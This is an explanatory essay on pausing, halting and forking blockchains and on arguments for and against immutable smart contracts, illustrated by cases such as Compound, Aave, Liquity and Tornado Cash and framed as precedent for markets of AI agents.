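# Pausing, halting and forking blockchains: precedents for markets of autonomous AI agents

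## How programs on a blockchain run, and where they can be stopped

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, without a central operator. Each computer, called a node, holds a copy of the record and checks every addition against the same rules. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, mostly records payments. Ethereum, which began running in 2015, also stores programs called smart contracts, which hold assets and run exactly as written when someone calls them. Developers have built exchanges, lending markets and currencies out of smart contracts, and much of the appeal was that no company or official could switch them off.

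Many programs on a blockchain can still be stopped. Developers write pauses into contracts, operators have halted some networks, and after a few large thefts a network's users have agreed to change its transaction record. An override is any act that stops or changes what the code would otherwise have done. People who build and use these systems disagree about whether overrides should exist and who should control them. The disagreement now matters for AI agents too, because they have begun to hold accounts and make payments on the same networks. This section begins by following a single transaction, because somebody could intervene at nearly every step.

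### From a signed message to a final record

A user controls an account with a private key, a secret number that the user's software picks at random. The software computes a public key and an address from it, and nobody can compute the private key back from those. The user signs a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature. *Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's public documentation, explains that people hold keys rather than cryptocurrency itself, which stays on the ledger. Anyone who has the key can spend the funds, and losing the key usually means losing the money. Groups therefore often use a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of keyholders sign. *Introduction to smart contracts* lists 4-of-7 among the common settings. With that setting, a group can lose three keys and still reach its funds, while a thief needs four keys to take them.

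A transaction is a signed message that names a recipient, an amount, the function to call if the recipient is a contract, and the most the sender will pay in fees. The fee covers gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. *Transactions* gives an example in which Bob sends Alice 1 ether, using 21,000 units of gas, and pays a fee of 0.0042 ether. His software broadcasts the message to the network, where it waits in a pool of pending transactions until a validator puts it into a block. A validator is an operator who helps decide which transactions enter the chain, usually with voting power that depends on how many tokens are staked (deposited as a bond) with it. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, each with one validator to propose a block, and 32 slots make an epoch of 6.4 minutes, according to *Part 2* of eth2book.info's online handbook to Ethereum.

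A transaction can still be reversed after it enters a block. Validators vote on the blocks, and over some minutes a block becomes "justified" and then "finalized". As long as honest validators control more than two-thirds of the stake, a finalized block stays in the chain permanently. If the chain finalizes two conflicting blocks, the protocol burns at least a third of staked ether, as eth2book.info explains. *Transactions* therefore puts the cost of undoing finality at many billions of dollars. Some newer networks drop the waiting period. On Arc, a chain from the payments company Circle, a transaction is either pending or final, according to Arc's *Transaction Lifecycle*.

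However, finality holds only under the rules that the nodes run, and those rules are software that node operators can replace, as Ethereum's operators regularly do. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 7* (2025) gave operators until 21:49 UTC on 3 December 2025 to install an upgrade named Fusaka, after which older software would no longer be compatible with the network. Such a change is called a fork, and if some operators refuse it, the chain can split in two. Fusaka was routine, but the same mechanism can take stolen money back from a thief if enough operators install software that changes the recorded balances, as happened on Ethereum in 2016 after the attack on an investment fund named The DAO.

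### Why a contract runs as written

No single machine runs a contract. Every node that checks a block runs the contract calls in it, from the same starting point, and must arrive at the same result. *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)* writes this as a function:

Y(S, T) = S′

Here S is the old state (all balances and all data that contracts have stored), T is the new set of valid transactions, and S′ is the new state. The function is deterministic, so if an operator tampers with a contract's result, the other nodes reject the resulting state. Unplugging a server doesn't stop a contract while other servers still run. A contract's code cannot change once its developer has deployed it.

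Nick Szabo, the cryptographer who coined the term "smart contract" in the 1990s, compared such a program to a vending machine. *Introduction to smart contracts* turns the comparison into a short program that sells cupcakes. It starts with a stock of 100 and rejects any purchase that is for less than 1 ether per cupcake or exceeds the stock. The first line of its refill function rejects any caller who isn't the owner.

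A pause is a small variation on that first line. The programmer adds a stored flag, a test at the top of each function that makes the call fail while the flag is on, and a rule about who may set it. Pausing the contract changes only its stored data, not its code, so whether anyone can pause it depends on what the developer wrote before deployment. The cupcake program has no flag, and its owner can never add one. Many developers keep the ability to change the program by having users call a fixed contract that forwards each call to a second one, whose address an administrator can replace. Users may then find that their calls run a different program than they did the day before, even though the code of both contracts is unchanged.

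Contract transactions are also all-or-nothing, which matters a good deal for attacks. If a test fails, or the gas runs out halfway, the network reverts every change the transaction made and keeps only the fee. When contract A calls contract B to move some tokens and B fails, A's changes are reverted too, unless A's programmer wrote code to handle the failure (Gupta, *Catching exceptions in Solidity*, a talk at an Ethereum developer conference; Solidity is the language of most Ethereum contracts). Pausing a contract therefore makes any contract that relies on it start failing as well, whether or not that contract's developers had any say in the pause.

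Another consequence is the flash loan, in which a contract lends a large sum without collateral on condition that the borrower repays it before the same transaction ends. If the borrower does not repay, the whole transaction reverts, including the loan. The lender therefore runs almost no risk of default, and a person with no capital can borrow millions for the length of one transaction. Traders use flash loans to profit from price differences between exchanges, and attackers use them to distort prices or exploit a bug at full scale. Nobody can intervene partway through such an attack, so unless somebody spots the transaction while it is still pending, a pause can only prevent further attacks.

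### What people have built on top

Most of the recorded incidents involve a few structures. One is the lending pool, where depositors put tokens into a contract and borrowers take them out against collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral loses too much value, the contract lets outsiders repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount. This process, called liquidation, protects depositors only if it happens promptly.

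The contract needs a price to determine when to liquidate, but it cannot fetch one from the internet. Nodes that did so at slightly different moments would get different prices and could no longer agree on the state. An oracle solves this by writing outside data onto the chain, where every node reads the same number. If that number is wrong, it can trigger thousands of liquidations that follow the code but make no sense at the actual market price.

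A stablecoin is a token meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. The two best known, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, are issued by companies that hold reserves and can block addresses. A bridge locks assets on one chain and issues claims to them on another, so if a thief steals all the locked assets, the claims are no longer backed by anything. A rollup processes transactions itself but relies on another chain, usually Ethereum, to record and enforce the results. On the rollup Linea, a component called the sequencer orders, builds and executes blocks before Ethereum finalizes them, according to Linea's *Transaction lifecycle*. This makes transactions faster for users and gives the sequencer's operator some control over which transactions are included.

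All of these contracts treat an AI agent with a key like any other account. The network checks that the signature matches the sender's address, but the message does not record whether a person, a script or a language model chose to sign. Anyone with the private keys controls the account, as *Ethereum accounts* states; *Transactions* less accurately describes a key-held account as one "managed by a human". An override on a contract or a network will therefore affect both agents and people, and an override for agents only would need a way to identify their accounts. Limits on the agent's own account are possible but easy to get wrong. Since 2025 the holder of an Ethereum key has been able to attach contract code to the account, such as a spending cap. The same key can also detach the code, so such a cap does not bind an agent that holds the key.

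### A map of overrides

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies overrides by how much they stop and who can trigger them. It distinguishes five scopes, from a whole network down to single accounts, and three kinds of authority. Keyholders (the paper's "signer set") are a fixed group whose signatures are enough to trigger an override. A delegated body is a council or committee with limited emergency powers, and it often has to report afterwards. A governance process is a formal vote or some other broad agreement among token holders, validators or users. The paper likens these to oligarchy, representative democracy and direct democracy. It identifies at least one real mechanism or episode for each of the fifteen combinations of scope and authority. The table gives one example per scope.

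| Scope | What the override reaches | Example | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Every user and application on a chain | BNB Chain's validators stopped producing blocks in October 2022, after a $570 million bridge exploit | Keyholders |
| Asset | One or more tokens, whoever holds them | The board of the Gnosis bridge halted outflows of several major tokens in November 2025 | Delegated body |
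| Protocol | One application, such as a lending market | Cork Protocol's team paused its remaining markets in May 2025, roughly an hour after an alert | Keyholders |
| Module | One feature of an application | MakerDAO voted on emergency settings for its USDC swap module in March 2023, when USDC lost its dollar price | Governance process |
| Account | Particular addresses | Sui's validators refused transactions from two addresses that held $162 million in stolen funds in May 2025 | Delegated body, then a vote on recovery |

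The grid shows two tradeoffs. A narrow override avoids harming bystanders, but somebody must have built the tool for it beforehand and must know which account or feature to stop. A small group can act within minutes, but at its own discretion, while a vote is more legitimate but may finish long after the money is gone. Elem and Talmon test these intuitions with a cost model and data on 705 exploits.

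The grid is useful, but some of its boundaries are matters of judgement. Elem and Talmon classify the BNB Chain halt under keyholders and the Sui freeze under a delegated body, though in both cases validators agreed among themselves to withhold their services. They list Tether's freezes as both asset controls and account controls. Such labels also matter outside the academic literature. When the exchange Bybit counted the network VeChain among those with hidden freezing powers, VeChain did not dispute that it could block accounts, but it objected to the classification, saying that its validators enforce a blocklist its community approved by vote in 2019.

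The grid also has no column for automatic stops. A circuit breaker is a rule in code that stops or slows activity when a measurement crosses a set limit, and it has to be listed under whoever installed it or can reset it. Elem and Talmon acknowledge a related gap for systems that screen transactions before they run. The grid was designed for reactions to an attack, and they treat these systems as an extension of it.

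### Safety, liveness and the disagreement

Computer scientists distinguish between a system's safety and its liveness. Safety means that nothing bad happens, such as theft of funds or a balance becoming invalid. Liveness means that good things keep happening, above all that transactions continue to go through. An override usually protects safety by reducing liveness. If a guardian (a person or small group allowed to pause a protocol but not to run it) pauses an entire lending pool, the pause stops a thief from withdrawing funds but also prevents honest borrowers from adding collateral. If prices fall in the meantime, those borrowers may face liquidation as soon as the pause lifts. A narrower pause that stops liquidations but leaves repayments open reduces liveness less, although depositors then carry the risk of loans going bad.

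Elem and Talmon count theft among the bad things that safety rules out, but nodes do not check for theft. In a typical exploit of a contract, the signatures are valid, the attacker has paid the fee, and the contract has done what its code allows, so every node accepts the result. People judge from outside the code that the result is a theft. An override against theft therefore needs someone to make that judgement, or a rule that anticipates it, and communities are inconsistent about wanting either. They demand intervention in a crisis but regard the same power as a back door in quiet times. Elem and Talmon call this the immutability–intervention paradox.

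One response is that nobody should be able to stop the code, because anyone with the power to stop thieves could also stop honest users. On this view, a promise to use that power only against thieves is a much weaker safeguard than a contract in which the power does not exist. But without that power, a bug stays open after it is found, and anyone who wants to can exploit it.

Advocates of guardians consider that drawback too serious. They would give a few named people the power to pause, but not to move funds or change the rules, and hold them accountable afterwards. Others don't trust such people to act quickly enough or to use good judgment, and would rather write the stop into the code, with a limit that everyone can read in advance. That limit is hard to choose, because a rule that stops an attack may also stop an ordinary rush of withdrawals.

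One can also argue that the whole community should make the most serious decisions, because only the people who must live with a changed record have the standing to change it. Deciding this way takes days or weeks, and a minority that rejects the change can end up on a separate chain.

The remaining view is less demanding. It holds that users need no say in who can stop or change a system, provided they can always leave with their assets before a change applies to them. This requires a delay long enough for users to act and a way to leave without the operator's help. Both get in the way of an emergency fix that has to take effect immediately.

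## The case for code that nobody can stop

The case for unstoppable code relies on the claim that an emergency switch affects how people behave even while nobody uses it. The opposing view is that a switch can only help a contract, since its holders can use it against a thief and otherwise leave it alone. Economists once thought about central banks in much the same way. Stanley Fischer wrote in 1988 that until 1977 the general argument for fixed monetary rules had an obvious weakness, because a central bank with a free hand could always do whatever the rule would have required. The reply that changed the debate was that people act on what they expect the bank to do later, so its freedom to act has effects even when it doesn't use it.

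### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a person can often gain by giving up a choice, provided the other side can see that it is gone. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

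Schelling also noticed that the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. If someone can waive a commitment, the bargaining moves to that person. The holders of an override key are in this position, so anyone who would profit from an exception has a reason to persuade, bribe, threaten or sue them. People without a key are safer. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver cannot control the lock, and a Yale rule that stops instructors from changing a recorded grade.

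The same reasoning applies to promises. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges, and it is valuable because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way to bind themselves. A contract without an administrator comes fairly close to one. Anyone can deploy it, the other party can read its terms, and it works between strangers who could never take each other to court.

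Nick Szabo's *The Idea of Smart Contracts* (1997) proposed building contractual terms into hardware and software so that breaking them would be expensive or impossible. One of his examples was a car bought on credit. The lender can use a back door into the car's lock only after the borrower has missed payments for some time, and the final payment permanently disables the back door. Szabo therefore accepted some powers to intervene, but he wanted both parties to know the conditions beforehand and neither to be able to change them.

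### Why good intentions are not enough

Choosing trustworthy keyholders may not solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that discretion can lead to bad outcomes even when the authority is benevolent and well informed. Their simplest example is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. If people believed that the government would never pay for dams, they would stay away. But they know that the government will want to protect any houses already there, so they build, and the government builds the dams. With patents, the policy people expect can discourage something useful. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this may not bother to invent.

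The mathematics has two periods. People make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and S measures how well society does. X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how people's decisions respond to policy. When the government comes to choose π₂, x₁ already lies in the past, so its best choice satisfies

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at each date, given what has already happened. The best plan made at the outset has to satisfy a longer condition, with this term added to the left-hand side:

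(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much people's first decision depends on the policy they expect later. A government that decides afresh each time leaves this term out. The result is worse than the best plan unless the term is zero.

For a smart contract, x₁ is how much people deposit and π₂ is what the keyholders do after a theft. Suppose the keyholders spread the loss over all users, including those who avoided the market that failed. That may well be the kindest decision at that point, since people have already made their deposits. But if people foresee it, the cautious have less reason to deposit and the reckless have less reason to avoid the risky market.

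This argument counts only against discretionary stops. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can be "activist", setting out in advance a different response to each circumstance. A withdrawal limit that everyone could read before depositing is also a commitment. Kydland and Prescott therefore give little support to ruling out all stops, unless one also believes that nobody can write a good rule beforehand.

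### A worked example

Some numbers show how much depends on the chance of misuse. Suppose that a deposit of 100 grows to 110, but there is a 5% chance that a bug destroys everything. If nobody can stop the code, the deposit is worth on average

0.95 × 110 = 104.5

Now add an override that recovers half the money after a bug. With probability p, someone misuses it and the depositor loses everything. The deposit is then worth

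(1 − p) × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5) × 110 = (1 − p) × 107.25

The override adds 2.75 if nobody ever misuses it. It is worth having only if p is below about 2.6%.

In general, let q be the chance of a bug and r the share that the override recovers. The override pays if

p < rq / (1 − q + rq)

The final value of 110 cancels out. When bugs are rare, the right-hand side is close to rq, so as a rule of thumb the chance of misuse has to be smaller than the chance of a bug times the share recovered.

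| Chance of a bug | Share recovered | Override pays if misuse is less likely than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

People who care about the average outcome will deposit their money only if these values exceed the original 100. If they think p is 8%, the deposit with an override is worth only 98.7, so they will keep their money even if nobody has misused the override. An override can also attract depositors. If the chance of a bug is 10%, the unstoppable contract is worth 99 and attracts nobody, while an override with a 2% chance of misuse raises the value to 102.4. A power to intervene may therefore persuade people to join when the code is new and risky.

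The example assumes that an override doesn't change the chance of a bug, but the flood plain suggests otherwise. If developers test less carefully because they can always pause the code, and the chance of a bug rises from 5% to 10%, the override's benefit disappears even when p is zero.

Other changes favour the override. If misuse costs depositors a fifth of their money instead of all of it, the break-even point rises from 2.6% to 12.8%. Depositors who mainly fear losing everything should also tolerate a higher p, perhaps up to 5%, because their chance of total loss is p with the override and 5% without it.

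A contract that has held a lot of money for years without an accident probably has a lower q than a new one, but p need not fall with age and may even rise as there is more to steal. With a 1% chance of misuse, the override is worth having while q is 5% but not once q falls to 1%. This is an argument for starting with an override and later removing it permanently. The exchange Balancer did something similar with pause windows that expire.

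This arithmetic assumes that depositors know p, the chance that the keyholders will misuse the override. In practice they don't. They can count the keyholders and perhaps look up their names, but they can hardly tell a 1% chance of misuse from a 5% chance, which is the difference between a worthwhile override and a harmful one. If the contract has no override, anyone who can read the code can check that this particular risk is zero. That may be the best argument for leaving the override out, though it is easy to overlook in the arithmetic.

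### Rules that strangers can check

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular (*Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle*, 2020). A rule that gives 2 ETH to anyone who mines a block is credibly neutral, but a rule that gives Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not, even if Bob deserves them. Buterin's four rules for designing such mechanisms are to write no specific people or outcomes into the mechanism, make both the code and its execution public, keep it simple, and avoid changing it often.

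Frequent changes are a problem because they let people choose today's winners, whom the designers of an old rule could not have known. Users must also be able to see that other users find the mechanism fair, since a network is of little use to them if everyone else leaves. By these standards, a pause key held by five named people is suspect, and a vote to compensate particular victims is worse.

The supporters of Ethereum Classic, the chain that kept the original record when Ethereum reversed the DAO theft in 2016, go further. Their declaration that August (Ethereum Classic, 2016) states that "code is law" and rules out changing past transactions for any reason. It concedes that a rescue "felt right" at first, but objects that people around the world have different laws and beliefs, and that nobody has the standing to decide for all of them which transfers were wrong. On the network's tenth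 anniversary, Ethereum Classic (2025) restated the principle that immutability is meaningless unless it is unconditional.

Schelling gives a reason for this seemingly dogmatic position. Any loophole that the other side can see weakens a commitment, because everyone can foresee the argument for using it. A community that has made one exception for a sympathetic victim will find it harder to refuse the next.

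Still, Ethereum Classic's declaration that it would never rewrite its record does not bind anyone the way code does. It allows forks for upgrades and bug fixes, and someone has to judge what counts as a bug. In 2017 the community changed the rules for issuing new coins and capped the supply. The promise also offers less protection on a network too small to stop others from rewriting the record. In 2019 and 2020, attackers who had gained most of the network's mining power reversed their own payments and spent the same coins twice. The first of these thefts came to about $1.1 million.

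Buterin does not demand unconditional neutrality. He calls it a fallacy to reject everything that cannot be perfectly neutral, because a community would then solve only problems that have easy neutral solutions. He accepts imperfectly neutral mechanisms for a while, preferably with time limits and a way for users to leave. EtherWorld reports a later speech in which he argued that Ethereum's base layer must stay impartial. Developers can meet that demand and still build pauses into their own applications. The Ethereum Foundation now lists censorship resistance among four properties that nothing else may displace in Ethereum's development. It also wants users to have the final say over their assets and their "agents".

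### Two systems without an off switch

Uniswap v2, an exchange that opened in 2020, is an example of this design. Its core contracts hold pairs of tokens deposited by users and set the price from the amounts of each token in the pool. Nobody can pause trading, replace the code or block withdrawals. The only special power belongs to an address controlled by Uniswap's governance, which can divert a sixth of the 0.3% trading fee that otherwise goes to depositors. Using it reduces depositors' future income but doesn't affect their deposits. When the developers wanted a better exchange, they deployed new contracts alongside the old ones and let users decide whether to move.

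Liquity v1, launched in 2021, is a more ambitious case because it is a lending system. Users deposit ether and borrow a dollar stablecoin named LUSD against it, keeping collateral worth at least 110% of the loan. The system has no administrator and no governance vote that could change its terms, but the developers wrote an emergency procedure into the code before launch. If the total collateral falls below 150% of the total debt, the contract lets outsiders liquidate any loan with less than 150% collateral and blocks new borrowing that would lower the overall ratio further. A borrower with 130% collateral, who would normally be safe, can then be liquidated, but borrowers can read this rule before taking out a loan.

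Removing a contract's administrator removes only one way to intervene, and both systems still depend on people who have others. Many Uniswap v2 pools contain USDC, so Circle, which issues it, could in principle block a pool's address. Liquity v1 gets the price of ether mainly from one oracle, whose operators can still change how it works. Most users also reach both systems through websites, whose operators can close them or restrict access.

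### Van Loon and the law of immutable contracts

A US appeals court gave developers another reason to remove their own control. Tornado Cash is a set of contracts that mix users' deposits so that observers cannot easily tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. Its developers had irrevocably given up the power to change the mixing pools, and even an attacker who later took over the project's governance could not alter them. In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, prohibited Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Six users sued, arguing that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the government block only "property" and that the contracts were not property. They lost in the district court (Morgan Lewis, 2024).

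On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed with them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. According to Mondaq, the court gave no special deference to OFAC's definition of property, because the Supreme Court had recently ended that practice in another case. It instead used the ordinary meaning of property, which is something a person can own. The court reasoned that nobody, including their creators, can own these contracts, because nobody can change them, remove them or exclude others from using them. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) adds that the contracts also failed to meet the Treasury's own definitions.

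The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and the district court declared them unlawful the following month. In August 2025, however, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury did not reach a verdict on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

The ruling is narrow. It interprets one statute, which Congress could amend, and binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The law firm BCLP doubts that the reasoning would protect the many projects whose members keep some control over their networks. Within those limits, developers benefit from having no switch, much as the sign on Schelling's truck protects the driver. The lack of a switch also leaves the authorities unable to stop North Korean hackers from using the pools.

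### Threats are commitments too

A device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable, and Schelling spent more of his essay on threats. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, so the victim may reasonably doubt it. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) shows how a contract removes that doubt. It models a game as a tree of possible moves and a contract as a "cut" that deletes some of its owner's later moves, so the other players have to plan around the moves that remain. In one example, the best contract commits its owner to an infinitely bad outcome for both players unless the other player accepts a payoff of −1, which leaves the owner with 1.

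With one such contract, the game becomes a Stackelberg game, named after the economist who in 1934 modelled a dominant firm that commits first. With two, the first contract can depend on the second and punish the wrong choice. Going first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that with many contracts, finding the equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, so nobody may be able to work out where the commitments lead.

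*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies the idea to the auctions in which users bid for block space. Suppose three bidders value a slot at 6, 8 and 10, and two slots are for sale. In an ordinary auction, the two higher bidders each pay slightly more than 6, gaining about 2 and 4, and the seller earns about 12.

Now the highest bidder deploys a contract that bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and otherwise bids a little over 6 as before. If they comply, the highest bidder gets a slot and gains almost 10. The others draw lots for the remaining slot, which gains the lowest bidder 3 on average and the middle one 4. Both do better than in the ordinary auction, so both comply, and the seller earns almost nothing. The scheme fails if the middle bidder values a slot at more than twice what the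 lowest does.

This result holds in a model where bidders know each other's valuations and can all commit through contracts. Landis and Schwartzbach do not claim that anyone has carried out such an attack on Ethereum, but they suggest that the theory may help predict how advanced AI systems with access to a blockchain would behave. Software agents would presumably find it easier than people to read one another's contracts and respond.

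A threat can also hurt the person who made it. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would prefer to call it off, but they can't if an unstoppable contract enforces it. He also noted that being unable to make binding promises can protect people. For example, a secret ballot frustrates a voter who wants to sell his vote, but it also makes him hard to coerce. So it isn't obvious that a market gains when every participant can make any commitment.

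### Committing to the flaw

The more ordinary danger is a mistake in the code. Depositors believe they are relying on a promise such as "you can always withdraw your share", but everyone is bound by the program as written, including any errors that its authors and auditors missed. Ethereum Classic's supporters accept this openly. One can respect their consistency and still doubt that many depositors knowingly agreed to be bound by such errors.

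The developers of Liquity's next version again launched contracts that they could not change. In February 2025, a few weeks after the launch, they found a problem in the pools that absorb bad loans. They could not repair or pause the contracts, so they asked users to withdraw and deployed corrected contracts in May. Users had time to leave because the developers found the problem before an attacker did. If an attacker had found it first, nothing in the design would have recovered any of the money.

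The case is therefore much stronger for some programs than for others. Uniswap v2's core is short, does one thing and has run for years, so its chance of an undiscovered bug is probably small. A lending market that keeps adding new kinds of collateral has to change its settings, and every addition brings risks that nobody could have tested for at the start. Developers who gave up all control of such a market on the first day would commit their depositors to decisions about assets that did not yet exist.

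## The case for guardians who can pause a contract

A lending market that keeps adding new kinds of collateral will probably contain a serious mistake eventually. People who favour guardians want somebody to be able to respond by pausing the contract, but to have no other powers.

In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a bug, misuse cost depositors everything. If the worst a guardian can do is pause the contract for no reason, and the delay costs depositors 1% of their money, the deposit is worth 0.99 × 107.25, or about 106.2, even if misuse is certain. Without the override, it is worth 104.5. The case for guardians is therefore strong if a wrongful pause costs this little and the guardian can pause the part of the contract that fails, but sometimes one of these conditions doesn't hold.

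### How a pause works

Many developers use a ready-made emergency stop called Pausable, which is part of a free library of contract code published by the security company OpenZeppelin. It supplies the stored flag and the test that a pause needs. The developer adds the label "whenNotPaused" to every function that the pause should stop. While the flag is on, calls to those functions fail with an error named EnforcedPause, according to the code on Sourcify, a public repository of contract source code. Turning the flag on also publishes a notice on the chain.

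The module doesn't specify who may pause a contract. Outsiders cannot call its pausing function directly, so the developer has to write a public function that calls it and restrict who can use that function. Without that restriction, anyone could pause the contract. OpenZeppelin warns in its instructions for Stellar, another network, that the pausing helpers there don't check authorization.

Suppose Alice tries to deposit 10 ether while the contract is paused. Her call fails, so she keeps the 10 ether and loses only the fee. The same happens if she signed before the pause but a validator included her transaction after it. Functions without the label keep working. A second label, "whenPaused", lets a function run only while the contract is paused, and developers can use it for emergency functions.

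The programming is therefore easy. The difficult decisions are which functions get the label and who can set the flag.

### The guardians of Compound and Aave

Compound, a lending market on Ethereum, added a guardian in 2019 because a new timelock was about to slow down its administrators. OpenZeppelin (2019) audited the change. The timelock required at least two days' public notice before any administrative action, so that users who disliked a change could leave first. An honest administrator who learned of a critical bug would have faced the same delay, whereas the guardian could act immediately.

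The guardian could stop new deposits, new loans, transfers of deposit receipts, and liquidations, but not withdrawals or repayments. Users could therefore leave during the two days' notice, and a hostile guardian could not trap their money. The drawback is that the guardian could not stop a thief from exploiting a bug in the withdrawal function.

The auditors found one way around the guarantee. If Compound ever accepted its own deposit receipts as an asset, the guardian could block withdrawals and repayments in that market by stopping transfers, because both depend on transfers. Compound's developers had no plans to do this.

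In the first draft the guardian could also lift a pause. Compound took that power away and left it to the administrator, who acts through the timelock. They were separated because a needless pause delays users for a while, whereas resuming too early gives an attacker another chance to take money that may never be recovered. It therefore makes sense to pause on weak evidence but resume only on strong evidence. Gearbox's *Pausable/Unpausable admin*, the instructions of another lending protocol, allows a single key to pause but recommends a multisig for unpausing. According to Base's *pause activity*, the network's token standard also separates the two roles, so that more people can be allowed to pause a token than to restart it.

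A contract could go further and let almost anyone pause it. Toyota let every worker on an assembly line stop the whole line, and Alston, Killian and David report in *Killswitch Protocols* that this contributed a good deal to its success against American carmakers. They doubt it would work without the high trust in Toyota's plants, and they warn that spreading control of a switch also makes hostile use more likely. Unlike a factory worker, a trader who has bet against a token may gain a lot from a needless stop.

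A slow restart also makes a mistaken pause last longer. One remedy is to let the pause expire. An emergency pause on withdrawals from Lido, a service for staking ether, lasts 11 days. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes a second committee that can extend the pause in certain disputes.

Compound's guardian is a multisig whose members include people from the community, Compound Labs (the company that first built the protocol) and security firms. OpenZeppelin, one of those firms, helped write the policies for using the pause, so its general enthusiasm for pauses is not impartial. Token holders later allowed the same multisig to cancel malicious governance proposals, but they must renew that power periodically, according to Tally, a site for governance votes.

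Aave, a larger competitor, has two guardian multisigs, one for pausing markets and one for cancelling governance proposals. Each needs signatures from five of its nine members to act. Aave's third version can restrict activity in two ways. Freezing an asset, the milder one, stops new deposits and new loans but leaves everything else open. A full pause also stops repayments, withdrawals and liquidations, either for one asset or for the whole market, and the guardian can lift it without a vote.

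| Action | Compound v2 guardian | Compound III guardian | Aave v3, milder setting | Aave v3, full pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New deposits | Can stop | Can stop | Stopped | Stopped |
| New loans | Can stop | Can stop | Stopped | Stopped |
| Repayments | Cannot stop | Can stop | Open | Stopped |
| Withdrawals | Cannot stop | Can stop | Open | Stopped |
| Liquidations | Can stop | Can stop | Open | Stopped |

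Compound's newer version, Compound III, no longer guarantees the exits. Compound's *Governance* lists five switches: supply, transfer, withdraw, absorb (liquidation) and buy (the sale of seized collateral). Borrowers take out loans through the withdraw function and repay them through the supply function. A guardian who wants to stop new loans therefore has to stop depositors' withdrawals as well.

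### A pause that bought time for a vote

In November 2025, Compound needed a guardian who could pause its contracts. The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals from USDC, USDS Markets* reports that the risk manager Gauntlet found a wrong price in three markets. The token sdeUSD was trading at $0.86, while Compound's oracle still valued it at $1.06.

If such a market lends up to 85% of the value of collateral (an illustrative figure), a trader can buy a million tokens for $860,000, borrow $901,000 against them and never repay. The trader keeps $41,000, or more if the token has fallen further, and the depositors are left with tokens worth less than the loan.

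Token holders were already voting on safer settings, but these could not take effect immediately, so Compound paused new loans and withdrawals in the three markets while letting people keep repaying and adding collateral. On 6 November, around three hours before the new settings took effect, the price of deUSD, the token behind sdeUSD, began to collapse. By the evening it was worth about three cents. Without the pause, borrowers would have had those three hours to exchange nearly worthless tokens for real dollars at the old price.

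The pause also locked out people who had done nothing risky. Ledger's *Earn* (2025), a notice from a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, told customers that they could not withdraw USDC or USDS they had lent through the provider Kiln until the vote took effect. Many of them had probably never heard of deUSD. OpenZeppelin argues that pausing a protocol shields others that use it, because calls to it fail, but for Kiln's customers the failed calls were their own withdrawals. The pause still looks worthwhile, because these customers lost access for a day or two and could otherwise have lost money.

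### How a badly chosen pause does harm

The damage can be worse when prices fall during the pause. Suppose Bob has borrowed $100 against $150 of ether, and outsiders may liquidate him once his collateral is worth less than 120% of the loan. A guardian pauses everything, and ether falls by 25%, which cuts his collateral to $112.50. If repayment were still open, he could pay back $20, which would raise his collateral to about 141% of the loan and make him safe again. Instead he has to wait until the pause ends and then try to repay before liquidation software acts. If a liquidator gets in first, repays $50 of the loan and takes $55 of ether, Bob loses $5 that he was ready to protect by repaying during the pause.

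Now suppose the guardian stops only liquidations, and ether falls by 40%. Bob's collateral is then worth $90, so he has little reason to repay his $100 loan, and the depositors lose the difference. Liquidators would normally have stepped in at $120, when the collateral still covered the whole loan.

These examples suggest leaving repayments open whenever possible and restarting liquidations last. Aave's guardian can keep liquidations off for up to four hours after lifting a pause, so borrowers can repay first. Aave v3 also has a "Sentinel" feature, which Gauntlet's *guide to protocol risk controls* describes as a grace period for liquidations after a network outage or an oracle failure.

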